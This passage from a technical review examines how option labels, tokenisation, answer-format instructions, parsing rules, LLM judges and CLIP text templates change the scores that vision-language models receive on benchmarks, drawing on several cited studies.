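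V\*Bench has fewer than 200 questions, or 596 counting versions with reordered options, so a four-point range is about 25 answers. These tests are also weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which are much more capable than the small GPT-5.2 models.

### How a bracket can hide a letter

Rosenthal and colleagues traced part of the problem to the way models read text. A program called a tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Every token has its own vector, and the model works with these vectors rather than with letters. The same label can therefore reach the model in different forms:

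| Label in the prompt | Tokeniser | Tokens | Is "A" a separate token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. | Qwen2 | "A" + "." | Yes |
| A) | Qwen2 | "A" + ")" | Yes |
| (A) | Qwen2 | "(A" + ")" | No |
| (A) | Gemma | "(" + "A" + ")" | Yes |

In the third row, the tokeniser has merged the opening bracket and the letter into one token. A person still sees an A, but "(A" and "A" are separate entries in the model's vocabulary, so the model has to learn any connection between them during training.

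The instruction then calls for "A" without the bracket. The model can copy "A" if it is a separate token among the options, but if only the fused token "(A" appears there, the model has to link the two. The team measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of fused and bare labels, where 1 means that they point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. The average was 0.61 for Phi-4, 0.27 for LLaVA-OneVision and 0.03 for LLaVA-1.5.

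When a layout did not keep labels as separate tokens, accuracy fell by an average of 43.4 points for LLaVA-1.5, 30.6 for LLaVA-OneVision, 18.3 for Qwen2-VL and 5.0 for Phi-3.5. It did not fall for Qwen2.5-VL or Phi-4. Gemma's tokeniser kept every label as a separate token, and Gemma-3's accuracy varied the least.

In Qwen2.5-VL, the team found four attention heads that focused strongly on the option labels and seemed to help copy the chosen one. Attention heads are small components that each control part of how a model draws on earlier tokens when it produces a new one. The team measured the gap in attention between the top label and the runner-up. On V\*Bench, the combined gap was 0.65 for lowercase letters, with 80.1 percent accuracy, and 0.50 for Roman numerals, with 74.3 percent. The correlation between gap and accuracy was 0.93 on both datasets they checked.

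A plausible explanation is that the bracket fuses with the letter, so the bare letter disappears from the options, attention to the labels becomes less decisive, and the model copies the wrong label or none. But the team did not test this sequence as a whole. They measured attention with a colon after every label, so there were no fused brackets, and they used a model that fusion did not harm. The correlations are also based on only four or five sets of labels.

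Fusion can't be a sufficient cause either. LLaVA-OneVision's tokeniser fuses both "(A" and "(a", yet the model scored 90.7 percent on A-OKVQA with "(A)" and 42.4 percent with "(a)", with the options on separate lines in both cases. Qwen2.5-VL has the same type of tokeniser and handled both layouts well. Fusion seems to create a difficulty that only some models have learned to overcome.

On A-OKVQA with line breaks, changing the option labels from "A." to "(A)" made almost no difference to LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy but lowered Qwen2-VL's by 7.6 points. Rosenthal and colleagues say that MMMU and MMMU-Pro rely on the "(A)" format. A similar loss on MMMU would make Qwen2-VL look worse at college-level questions because of how the options are labelled.

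Another possible explanation is that models do best with the labels they saw most often in training. To test this, the team used labels that are rare in multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5-VL averaged 76.7 percent on V\*Bench with "alpha", "beta" and so on, compared with 75.5 percent with numbers and 79.9 percent with capital letters. It scored only 60.8 percent with everyday words such as "key" and "desk". Models can evidently use unfamiliar labels, but words with an unrelated meaning seem to lower accuracy.

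### Choosing a layout on one benchmark and using it on another

If layout matters this much, an evaluator might choose the best layout for each model on a small labelled set and use it on every dataset. Rosenthal and colleagues tested this by finding each model's best layout on HRBench-4K, using it on the other four datasets, and comparing the results with those from each dataset's standard layout. They repeated the test with V\*Bench as the selection set.

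| Tested on | Average change, layout chosen on HRBench-4K | Average change, layout chosen on V\*Bench |
|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | +22.3 points | +21.6 points |
| MMBench | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| V\*Bench | −1.0 | – |
| HRBench-4K | – | −0.4 |

The large gain on A-OKVQA came almost entirely from LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, the three models whose accuracy collapsed with the dataset's standard layout. Each gained at least 40 points. On the other datasets, average accuracy stayed within about one point of the standard layout's, although individual models lost as much as 3.6 points or gained as much as 2.9.

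Choosing prompts on validation data therefore helped avoid very low accuracy but was poor at finding gains that carried over to another benchmark. Testing on another benchmark is harder than the usual test, in which the validation and test questions come from the same benchmark. But it better reflects the situation of someone who reads a tuned score and wants to use the model on a new task.

Asking a model to choose its own layout may also help avoid very poor results without any labelled answers. The team described the possible layouts to each of seven models and asked which would suit it best. Five picked capital letters, colons and line breaks, and LLaVA-OneVision picked the same with a bracket instead of a colon. Averaged over the datasets, these six choices ranked between 5th and 15th out of 48 and came within about 3 percent of the best layout's accuracy. Phi-4 chose numbers, full stops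 and commas, which ranked 34th. The six good choices don't necessarily show that the models understood their own weaknesses, since a person would probably have recommended the same conventional layout.

### Taking the options away

Users rarely give these models a list of possible answers, so Rosenthal and colleagues removed the options from three datasets and let the models answer freely. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, then judged each reply against a reference answer.

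Kendall's tau measures how closely the two rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that change order. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that as many pairs change order as keep it. Seven models form 21 pairs, so if 16 keep their order and 5 change, tau is (16 − 5) ÷ 21 = 0.52, which was the value on HRBench-4K. Tau was 0.67 on V\*Bench but only 0.09 on A-OKVQA, where the multiple-choice ranking barely predicted the other.

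Model rankings on A-OKVQA changed when the answer options were removed. Qwen2.5-VL had the best multiple-choice average, 86.8 percent, but the worst score without options, 30.3 percent. Phi-4 rose from fourth to first without options.

The free-answer results are weaker evidence than the multiple-choice ones. Without the options, a question may have several reasonable answers, and a judge given only one reference answer may reject some of them. The judge also came from the same family as two of the models, and the team did not systematically check its decisions on every dataset. The two rankings agreed most closely on V\*Bench, where questions such as what colour an object is are less open to dispute. The low figure for A-OKVQA may reflect the difficulty of marking free answers as well as a real difference in ability.

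The team also tried giving each model its own free answer before showing it the options. This should have reduced the variation between layouts if layout only interfered with working out the answer. The scores still varied about as much, which fits the idea that much of the variation comes from selecting and writing the label.

### Prompts and reasoning modes

Many newer models can reason at length before they answer, which might make them less dependent on the prompt, but there is little evidence on this. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) tested Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini through their ordinary chat apps, in a fast mode and a reasoning mode. The models had to read eye-test charts with 61 copies of the letter E and say which way each one pointed.

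One of the two prompts included a rule for working out a letter's direction from the position of its spine, and the other left the rule out. This is a change of content, unlike a new bracket or a misspelling. For each of the four charts on which every E pointed the same way, the team first checked whether a model's most frequent answer was the same under both prompts. They then compared the accuracy of the two prompts, counting every letter.

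| Model and mode | Same main direction with both prompts | Effect of the rule on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, fast | 100% | −8.3 points |
| Claude, reasoning | 100% | −9.4 |
| GPT, fast | 92% | +0.4 |
| GPT, reasoning | 100% | +1.8 |
| Grok, fast | 42% | +24.9 |
| Grok, reasoning | 100% | +3.8 |
| Gemini, fast | 75% | −7.6 |
| Gemini, reasoning | 50% | −12.9 |

Reasoning made Grok much less sensitive to the prompt but seems to have made Gemini more sensitive. A model can also answer consistently across prompts and still be wrong. In fast mode, Claude gave the same main direction with both prompts on every chart, but it got no letters right on the chart where every letter pointed up.

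The agreement figures are rough, because each is based on only about a dozen comparisons from four charts and at most three human operators. Some of the disagreement may not come from the prompt. When two operators gave Grok the same chart and prompt in fast mode, they got the same main direction only half the time, which is hardly better than the 42 percent agreement between different prompts. Grok's 25-point gain in accuracy is stronger evidence that the rule helped it.

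For Claude, the effect of the rule depended on whether the researchers used the chat app or Anthropic's API. Adding the rule lowered accuracy from about 80 to 72 percent in the app's fast mode, but raised it from 50.1 to 98.6 percent through the API. Wasif and colleagues could not isolate the cause, since the app and the API may differ in image processing, hidden instructions and model version. An evaluator who chose the prompt using API results would have picked the worse one for people using the app.

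## How output instructions and answer parsing change the score

A model can work out the right answer and still get no marks. Suppose a question asks how many bars a chart has, and the answer key lists "6". The prompt doesn't state a format, so the model replies "The answer is 6." The marking program uses exact match, meaning it accepts only text identical to the key, so it marks the reply wrong. It would also reject "6.0".

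An evaluator can prevent this by stating the format in the prompt or by loosening the parsing rule. *Pixtral 12B* (Agrawal, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) tests both methods on Pixtral, a generative model from Mistral AI, and on several rival models. The strict rule required a reply to end with "Final Answer:" followed by the exact answer. Of the three looser rules, Level 1 also accepted "Answer:", Level 2 ignored the asterisks that some models put around words to make them bold, and Level 3 accepted any reply that contained the correct answer. The table applies these rules to a question whose correct answer is "6".

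| End of the reply | Strict | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final Answer: 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answer: 6 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| \*\*Answer:\*\* 6 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The answer is 6. | No | No | No | Yes |
| Final Answer: 6.0 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Final Answer: 6000 | No | No | No | Yes |

The last reply is wrong, but level 3 accepts it because "6000" contains a 6. The team included level 3 only as an upper limit.

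If the correct answer is 6, a program that compares numbers instead of text would accept 6.0 and reject 6000. Evaluators can also allow a margin for values that a model reads off a chart. *CURV* (2026), a paper on chart questions, reports accuracy with margins of 0, 5, 10 and 20 percent. With the widest margin, an answer of 7 would also be marked correct.

### Mistral's experiments with prompts

Agrawal and colleagues compared "naive" prompts with "explicit" ones that state the answer format. A naive prompt might read "Select the correct answer from the options above", which doesn't specify whether to give the option's letter or its text. Under the explicit prompt for MMMU, the model must describe the image, reason step by step, and finish with "Final Answer:" followed by a single letter, or by a phrase or number if the question has no options.

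The table lists scores in percent under the strict rule, first with the naive prompt and then with the explicit prompt. VQAv2 has short questions about photos, and ChartQA has questions about charts.

| Model | MMMU | ChartQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.0 / 68.6 | 58.0 / 85.1 | 64.2 / 77.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.6 / 68.0 | 39.6 / 87.6 | 50.2 / 70.7 |
| Pixtral 12B | 45.8 / 52.0 | 84.3 / 81.8 | 78.9 / 78.6 |
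| Qwen2-VL 7B | 46.7 / 48.1 | 83.4 / 41.2 | 82.1 / 75.9 |
| Llama-3.2 90B | 27.0 / 53.7 | 3.9 / 33.8 | 52.6 / 67.0 |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 20.7 / 23.0 | 0.0 / 14.8 | 29.5 / 67.1 |

The explicit prompt raised Claude's ChartQA score by 48 points and cut Qwen2-VL's by 42. Some of the gains on ChartQA and MMMU may come from better reasoning, because the explicit prompts for those two benchmarks also include an instruction to reason. The VQAv2 prompt contains only a description of the answer's form and an instruction not to call a question unanswerable, yet Claude still gained 20.5 points and GPT-4o gained 13.6.

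Mistral had an interest in the results because it was evaluating its own model, Pixtral. It chose the explicit prompts because they reproduced the scores that OpenAI and Anthropic had published for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This was a useful check that the prompts did not lower the scores of the two strongest models, but Mistral did not apply it to Pixtral's closest competitors, Qwen2-VL and Llama-3.2 11B. On ChartQA, Pixtral beat Qwen2-VL by 40.6 points with the explicit prompt and by 0.9 points with the naive one.

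The team disclosed this by publishing its prompts and the scores both competitors received with looser parsing. It also adapted the prompt and grading to each open model. With these adaptations, Qwen2-VL scored 83.4 percent on ChartQA and 50.6 percent on MMMU, while Pixtral scored 81.8 and 52.0 percent without them.

### Looser marking of the same replies

To separate the effect of marking from that of the prompt, Agrawal and colleagues re-marked the same replies to the explicit prompts under each rule. These are the ChartQA scores.

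| Model | Strict | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 11B | 14.8% | 20.4% | 29.9% | 78.5% |
| Llama-3.2 90B | 33.8% | 33.9% | 35.6% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 41.2% | 73.8% | 73.8% | 77.5% |
| Pixtral 12B | 81.8% | 81.9% | 81.9% | 82.0% |

At level 1, Qwen2-VL recovered about three quarters of its loss, so most of the loss came from writing "Answer:" instead of "Final Answer:". Llama-3.2 11B made most of its gain at level 3, which accepts some wrong answers. Its true accuracy is still probably much closer to 78.5 than to 14.8 percent, since level 3 added almost nothing to Pixtral's score and so rarely accepted Pixtral's wrong answers. But Llama's replies may have given level 3 more chances to accept a wrong answer.

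On MMMU, Llama-3.2 11B's score rose from 23.4 percent under the strict level 1 rule to 41.0 percent at level 2, only because the parser ignored the asterisks. Changing the prompt to ask for "\*\*Answer:\*\*", with the asterisks, had nearly the same effect, raising the score to 41.9 percent under the strict rule.

An evaluator who tried both prompts on validation questions under the strict rule would pick the second and gain 19 points. This gain would probably carry over to the test questions because it isn't due to chance. But a person reading the replies might notice little difference, since the first prompt had already scored 45.3 percent at level 3. The evaluator would have found a prompt that suits the marking program but doesn't help someone who reads the answers themselves.

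### MMMU's random pick

MMMU's program searches replies for answers using regular expressions, which are text patterns. The patterns find numbers and concluding phrases in long replies, which keeps the program from taking a step in a calculation as the answer. If the program finds no valid answer, it marks an open question wrong but picks a random option for a multiple-choice question.

The random pick gives marks to a model that has not answered. Let c be the share of multiple-choice questions with a readable, correct answer, u the share with no readable answer, and k the number of options. Then:

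expected accuracy = c + u ÷ k

If the scorer replaces each unreadable reply with a random pick from four options, a model that never gives a readable answer scores 25 percent on average. A model that gives a readable answer to 80 percent of the questions and gets 60 percent of those right scores 53 percent on average under this rule (0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 ÷ 4), but 48 percent if unreadable replies count as wrong.

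The random pick also adds noise. On 900 four-option questions, the program would pick answers at random for 180 of this model's replies. This would add 45 marks on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.8 marks, or 0.6 percentage points. Two runs of the marking program on the same replies could easily differ by a percentage point.

When a parser can't read a reply and picks one of four options at random, it picks the correct one about a quarter of the time. Compared with marking by a person, this lowers the score if more than a quarter of the unreadable replies contain the correct answer, and raises it if fewer do.

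For GPT-4V in 2023, unreadable replies were a small problem. Yue and colleagues examined 150 of its errors and attributed 1 percent to answer extraction and 3 percent to refusals. (The sample would not include refusals for which the random pick happened to be right.)

Unreadable replies were more common in *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026), which tested five open models in compressed form on a single graphics card. Hasan and Lwowski scored the same MMMU replies with and without the random pick. The last column of the table multiplies the share of unreadable replies by one quarter, which assumes that every question had four options.

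| Model | No readable answer | Points added by random pick | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 27% | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 21% | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17% | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Pixtral-12B | 16% | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4% | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Each result comes from one set of random picks, so luck probably explains most of why Llama gained over three points more than expected and Gemma gained nearly three points less.

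Evaluators still use the rule. *ESC* (2026), a paper on getting vision-language models to correct their own mistakes, follows the official procedure for MMMU but counts unreadable replies as wrong for another benchmark, AI2D.

### When the parser fails

MMAD, a benchmark for industrial inspection, uses a program that matches a model's reply to the option with the closest spelling, however little they have in common. One question asked whether a part was defective, with the options "Yes" and "No", and a model replied "The object is a nail." The program matched this reply to "Yes" and marked it correct.

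Hasan and Lwowski found that Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1 percent on MMAD with this rule. When they counted unreadable replies as wrong, the same replies scored 52.2 percent. The rule did not change the scores of three other models, which always answered with a clear letter.

Human readers labelled 110 of the unreadable MMAD replies, without seeing the answer key, to find out what the models had answered. The model had committed to an option in only 23 percent of them, but MMAD's rule marked 72 percent correct. Marking them all wrong would also be unfair, because in 17 percent the model had given the right answer in words.

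On ScienceQA, the program searches for "The answer is X.", but Llama usually wrote "The answer is (X)." Hasan and Lwowski changed the program to accept both forms and to count any reply it still couldn't parse as wrong. Llama's score rose from 44.8 to 74.3 percent, almost entirely because the program now accepted answers in brackets.

Models that reason at length cause a different problem because they may mention several options before choosing one. The scoring program could extract an answer from every Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking response to the MMAD questions. The model scored 78.4 percent when the program took the last answer letter in each response and 68.9 percent when it took the first. MMAD's published code contains both extraction methods.

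Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look*, found an even larger difference on MMMU. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 425 validation questions with VLMEvalKit, a widely used evaluation tool. Its default parsing gave a score of 8.9 percent, which should have raised suspicion because it is far below random guessing. When they parsed the same saved replies with better rules, the score rose to 55.1 percent. These rules checked for the last explicit answer, then a letter in bold, then an option letter in the last line, and finally the text of an option near the end.

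### Is following the format part of the test?

Evaluators disagree about whether a correct answer in the wrong format should get credit. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), a study of text models, counts unreadable replies as wrong because they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions. A practical argument for this is that a company feeding a model's replies into other software can't use a reply that the software can't read, however good the reasoning.

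Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, agree that following a format is an important ability but argue that it should not distort tests of other abilities, such as factual knowledge or mathematical reasoning. They told 36 text models to end their replies with "Final answer:" and the answer, and compared a program's marks with those of a language model. (People who checked a sample agreed with the language model 97.5 percent of the time.)

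On multiple-choice questions, the program scored Qwen-3 32B 23.8 points too low, which dropped it about 18 places in the ranking. Only 0.5 of those points were lost because the program could not find an answer. The rest were lost because it found the answer but failed to match it to the key. The model had therefore followed the main instruction but lost marks over details of what it wrote next. Gemma-3 4B, a much smaller model, lost no points and rose six places.

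Marking the content is the better choice for a benchmark like MMMU, which is meant to test college-level knowledge and reasoning. The argument about following instructions also fails if the prompt never stated the format, as with Mistral's naive prompts. A strict score is still useful to people who need output in a fixed form, and evaluators can calculate both scores from the same replies. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* similarly marked its Korean replies again with a better parser and concluded that parsing errors were unlikely to explain why models ranked differently in Korean and English.

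### How much prompt sensitivity comes from marking

If a scoring program can extract answers from the replies to one prompt but not to another, the model will seem more sensitive to prompts than it is. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that this explains much of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported. They tested seven text models on six benchmarks with 12 prompts each, and compared conventional scoring with an LLM judge, a language model that is given the question, the answer key and the reply and decides whether the reply is correct.

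On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the 12 prompts was 28 points with conventional marking and 0.5 points with the judge. With the judge, the average correlation between two prompts' rankings of four open models also rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order.

This is only indirect evidence about parsing, because switching to the judge changed how the models answered as well as how the team marked them. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method was log-likelihood scoring, which does not use written replies and takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. The results on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, are more relevant. The conventional program there could recognise equivalent expressions, and the correlation was 0.96 with both methods, so rules written for the type of answer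 worked as well as a judge.

Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. For 73 percent of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. On the other 27 percent, the prompt affected whether the model was correct, though the team took the result as evidence of stability. Average accuracy can stay the same when gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

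Results from vision-language models give their argument some support. Mistral's team had a language model write ten versions of its explicit prompts and scored the replies at level 3. For the four models tested, the standard deviation of the scores across versions was between 0.4 and 2.1 points. Pixtral averaged 49.5 percent on MMMU across the ten versions, compared with 52.0 percent with the prompt used for its main result.

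In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) tested four text models with five prompt formats and found that accuracy rose with the share of replies that a program could parse (a correlation of 0.825). When Phi-4 had to reply in JSON, it usually added a line of formatting code first, and the program could parse only 2.8 percent of its replies. Mehta limited replies to 24 tokens, which may have cut some off before the answer. Some formats also raised accuracy when nearly all replies were already parseable, so parsing failures don't fully explain the differences in accuracy.

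Rigid marking explains many of the largest drops in accuracy, but prompts also change which answer a vision-language model gives. *Promptception*'s parser agreed with human readers on more than 99 percent of replies from two models, yet those models' scores still varied with the prompt. Rosenthal and colleagues found that Roman numerals lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy even though nearly all its replies were valid.

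### Judges and better rules

LLM judges also cause parsing problems, because a program has to read their verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how prompts affect judges, found that one of Anthropic's Sonnet models gave malformed verdicts 32.7 percent of the time with one prompt and 12.2 percent with another.

A judge model may also inflate the score if it solves the question itself. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can read text in images, uses a GPT model only to extract answers, with instructions not to fill in missing answers or correct the reasoning.

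Some evaluators combine matching rules with a judge model. *MInfoVisQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about information-rich images in several languages, first uses a program to match answers, then uses GPT-6 Astra to check those that did not match. The second step can only raise a score, because it does not recheck answers the program accepted, even if the program wrongly accepted "6000" for "6".

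Carefully written parsing rules can be accurate without a judge model. The parser for *ASTERISM* (2026), a benchmark with several images per question, takes the last explicit answer in a reply and rejects replies that name several options. It agreed with a human marker on 599 of 600 replies from a model that reasons at length. Its developers wrote separate rules for letters, numbers, lists and short texts, and tested them on 2.66 million artificial replies, including empty and evasive ones.

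## Choosing text templates for CLIP-style image classifiers

Wording matters for CLIP and other contrastive models because the evaluator builds the whole classifier out of text, so a new template changes the vector for every class. The parsing problems of generative models can't affect their scores, since contrastive models don't write answers.

### From templates to a classifier

Suppose an evaluator has several class names and P templates. CLIP's text network turns template p, filled in with class name c, into a vector t(p, c), which the evaluator scales to length 1. To combine the templates, the evaluator averages the P vectors for each class and rescales the result:

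w(c) = [t(1, c) + t(2, c) + … + t(P, c)] ÷ P, rescaled to length 1

The image vector v also has length 1, so the dot product w(c) · v equals the cosine similarity. The classifier picks the class with the highest dot product.

In this invented example, each vector has two numbers instead of several hundred. The image shows a boxer dog and has the vector (0.6, 0.8). The classes are "boxer" and "beagle".

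| Text | "Boxer" vector | Cosine | "Beagle" vector | Cosine | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.60 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | Beagle |
| "A photo of a {}, a type of pet." | (0.0, 1.0) | 0.80 | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.60 | Boxer |
| Average of both, rescaled | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.99 | (0.95, 0.32) | 0.82 | Boxer |

Without context, "boxer" could equally mean an athlete, so its vector may be far from pictures of dogs. The second template removes the ambiguity.

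Rescaling changes the prediction in the last row from "beagle" to "boxer". Before rescaling, the averages are (0.5, 0.5) for "boxer" and (0.9, 0.3) for "beagle", and their dot products with the image are 0.70 and 0.78. The two "boxer" vectors point in very different directions, which makes their average short and lowers its score. *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (Allingham, Ren and colleagues, 2023) writes the combination as an average of similarity scores, which is equivalent to omitting the rescaling. Real templates probably give more similar vectors than these, so the two versions should rarely produce different predictions.

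The evaluator computes the class vectors once and reuses them for every image, so using eighty templates on a large dataset takes hardly more compute than using one.

### How much the wording adds

Allingham and colleagues report that CLIP ViT-B/16 scores 64.18 percent on ImageNet with class names alone, 66.92 percent with "A photo of {}." and 68.57 percent with a set of 80 hand-written templates. The gain from class names alone to the 80 templates is 4.4 points, or about 2,200 more images classified correctly out of the 50,000 that researchers normally use for the test.

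Radford and colleagues report a similar total gain but a different split. The template "A photo of a {label}." added 1.3 points, and the 80 templates added another 3.5. Averaged over 36 datasets, better templates added almost 5 points, about as much as using four times the computing power with class names alone.

"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, gives two reasons for putting class names in a text template instead of using them alone. Some class names are ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the word "crane" alone doesn't distinguish them. The captions in CLIP's training data are also usually full sentences, so a single word is an unusual input.

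Most of these gains are measured against class names alone, which few evaluators would use today. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead used "a photo of a {}." as the baseline in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* and tested three changes on ten datasets with five models. A template written for the dataset added 1.4 points on average, a full set of templates added 2.1, and descriptions of each class written by GPT-4.1-mini added 2.3. The 95 percent confidence intervals are wide (from about 0 to 4.5 points for the descriptions), so the results don't show which of the three is best.

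The language model needed only the class names to write its descriptions, so someone with no labelled images could get about the same improvement as the hand-written templates gave.

### Where the CLIP templates came from

Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP's templates to each dataset. They found that it helped to add "a type of pet" for pet breeds, to name the category for food and aircraft, and to put quotation marks around text or numbers that CLIP had to read. For satellite images, they used variants of "a satellite photo of a {label}."

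OpenAI's *Prompts for Image Classification* lists the class names and templates used for the CLIP paper's scores on 26 of its 27 main datasets. The class names were a choice too. For a dataset of facial expressions, the team used several names for some classes. The released versions of the Flowers102 and German traffic sign datasets didn't appear to include class names, so someone had to supply them before CLIP could be tested.

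The 80 ImageNet templates are varied. *Zero shot metadata*, part of the documentation for OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, includes "graffiti of a {c}.", "a {c} in a video game." and "itap of a {c}.", where "itap" stands for "I took a picture of". The templates for a dataset of car models included "i love my {}!" and "a photo of my clean {}."

The CLIP paper gives no procedure for choosing its 80 ImageNet templates. OpenAI's notebook on the templates reportedly describes about a year of trial and error using the labelled training images. The labels would therefore have helped to choose the templates, though not to train CLIP itself. This was ordinary practice. Maniparambil, Vorster and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing CLIP with GPT-4*, describe prompt engineering for CLIP as relying on subject expertise and a validation dataset.

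Radford and colleagues admitted that they had repeatedly checked CLIP on full validation sets. They also described their main collection of 27 datasets as "somewhat haphazardly assembled" and "undeniably co-adapted" with CLIP's development. To address this, they suggested creating a new benchmark designed for zero-shot tests.

The admission about validation sets covers CLIP's development in general, so it doesn't show how much validation labels influenced any particular template. Luck can't explain much of the ImageNet gain, because the templates added more than four points, while the standard error of a score near 68 percent on 50,000 images is about 0.2 points. Relying on labels is a bigger problem for someone with a new task, who may have no way to find out without them that quotation marks help or that "a type of pet" is worth adding.

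### Weighting templates without labels

Allingham and colleagues tried to use unlabelled images from the task instead of labelled ones. Their method assigns a weight to each template in a large pool.

The simplest version of the weight measures confidence. The method takes each image's similarity to its closest class and averages these similarities over all images. If a template suits the task, an image should usually match some class closely.

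On ImageNet, this version ranked the template "a example of a person practicing {}." highest, although most of the classes have nothing to do with people. The team identified two causes of this error. Words such as "person" are common in the training data and tend to produce high similarities with any image. People also appear in many test images without being the subject, as in SUN397, whose classes are places.

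To correct for common words, Allingham and colleagues subtracted the average similarity between each template's text and a varied set of internet images. They used the first 20,000 images of LAION-400M, a public collection, because CLIP's own training images are not public. After the correction, a template gets a high weight only if it matches the task's images better than it matches images in general. They report that the resulting weighted average beat both an equal average and hand-written templates on ImageNet, four of its variants and 11 more specialised datasets.

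The method sets the weights without labels, but people made choices before it ran. A variant that drops low-scoring templates needs a cut-off, although the plain weighted version does not. The team chose to use 20,000 images because that was enough for high performance, which researchers normally judge with labels. The most important choice is the pool of templates. At least one of them, "a cropped photo of the {}.", is also among the 80 ImageNet templates, so the pool may have benefited from earlier work with labelled images.

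AutoCLIP, another 2023 method, reportedly sets new template weights for each image, favouring templates whose class texts match that image well. The user therefore doesn't need a set of images from the task, but someone must still decide how far the weights may depart from equal. If developers choose that setting by comparing benchmark accuracy, every later user relies on a choice made with labelled data.

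Test-time prompt tuning, or TPT, which Shu, Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes the template itself. It makes many altered copies of a single test image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and keeps the copies on which CLIP is most confident. It then adjusts the prompt's vectors to make the average prediction over those copies more certain. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

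H = −[q(1) ln q(1) + q(2) ln q(2) + … + q(C) ln q(C)]

Here q(c) is the average probability of class c over the selected copies, and C is the number of classes. If CLIP gives "boxer" 60 percent and "beagle" 40 percent, H is 0.67. Moving to either 90 and 10 percent or 10 and 90 percent lowers H to 0.33. The method therefore depends on CLIP already giving the right class the highest probability, and it can make a wrong answer more confident.

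TPT uses no labels while it runs, but its developers had to choose the number of copies, the share to keep, the size of each adjustment and the starting prompt. If they chose these settings by comparing accuracy on labelled benchmarks, the method's "zero-shot" score on those benchmarks benefited from the labels.

### Few training images, many validation images

The same problem appears when researchers adapt CLIP with a few labelled images per class. Li and colleagues studied one common approach in August 2026. It averages the vectors of a class's labelled images to get m(c), then mixes the result with the class's text vector t(c):

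p(c) = λ × m(c) + (1 − λ) × t(c)

The classifier is the ordinary zero-shot one when λ is 0 and ignores the text when λ is 1. Related methods have similar settings, which researchers have usually chosen using more labelled images than the few used for training, often from the test set itself. According to Li and colleagues, the original version of Tip-Adapter, which compares new images with stored labelled ones, searched for its two main settings on the test set.

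To choose λ, they tested 101 values. For each one, they removed each labelled image in turn, recalculated its class average from the others, and checked whether the classifier labelled the removed image correctly. They kept the value that gave the most correct labels. This method needs at least two images per class but no validation set.

Choosing λ on the test labels was bad practice, but it raised accuracy by only 0.8 points over this legitimate method across ten datasets and five models.

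Calculating λ from a formula, which requires no labels, worked much worse. The team worked out the value that should bring the mixed vectors closest to the true class averages. This value averaged 0.96, which gave the text almost no weight, while the most accurate value averaged 0.33. Accuracy was 8.5 points lower with the formula's λ than with the best λ. Part of the reason is that CLIP's text and image vectors are separated by an offset that points in roughly the same direction for every class. The formula counts this offset as error in the text vectors, but moving all the classes together barely changes which one is closest to an image. In a follow-up test, removing the shared offset recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy.

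Validation labels helped another method, GDA, much more. GDA models how image vectors spread around their class average, then adds its scores to the zero-shot scores. The table shows Li and colleagues' average accuracy when they fixed the weight of GDA's scores in this sum at 1, estimated it from the training images as above, or chose it on validation images.

| How the weight was set | 2 images per class | 16 images per class |
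|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 57.8% | 79.2% |
| Estimated from the training images | 64.6% | 79.0% |
| Chosen on validation images | 70.2% | 79.5% |

A reader who ignored the validation set would overestimate GDA's accuracy by at least 5.6 points with two training images per class, and by half a point with 16.

A validation set can also be far larger than the training set. *LE-GDA* (Maniamfu, Kiketa and colleagues, 2026) follows a common protocol but caps the validation images per class at the larger of 30 and 3,000 divided by the number of classes. For EuroSAT, a satellite dataset with ten classes, the cap is 300 images per class. A "one-shot" result could therefore rest on one training image and up to 300 validation images for each class.

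Maniamfu and colleagues also found that GDA's reference code chose the weight for ImageNet on the same 50,000 images that it used for the final score, though it kept validation and test images apart on the other ten datasets. For their own comparison, they divided ImageNet's 50 validation images per class into 10 for choosing settings and 40 for testing, and gave GDA and their extension of it the same training and validation images. Even with this equal access to validation labels, the extension raised accuracy with 16 images per class from 78.01 to 79.54 percent, averaged over 11 datasets and four versions of CLIP.

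### When nobody gets a validation set

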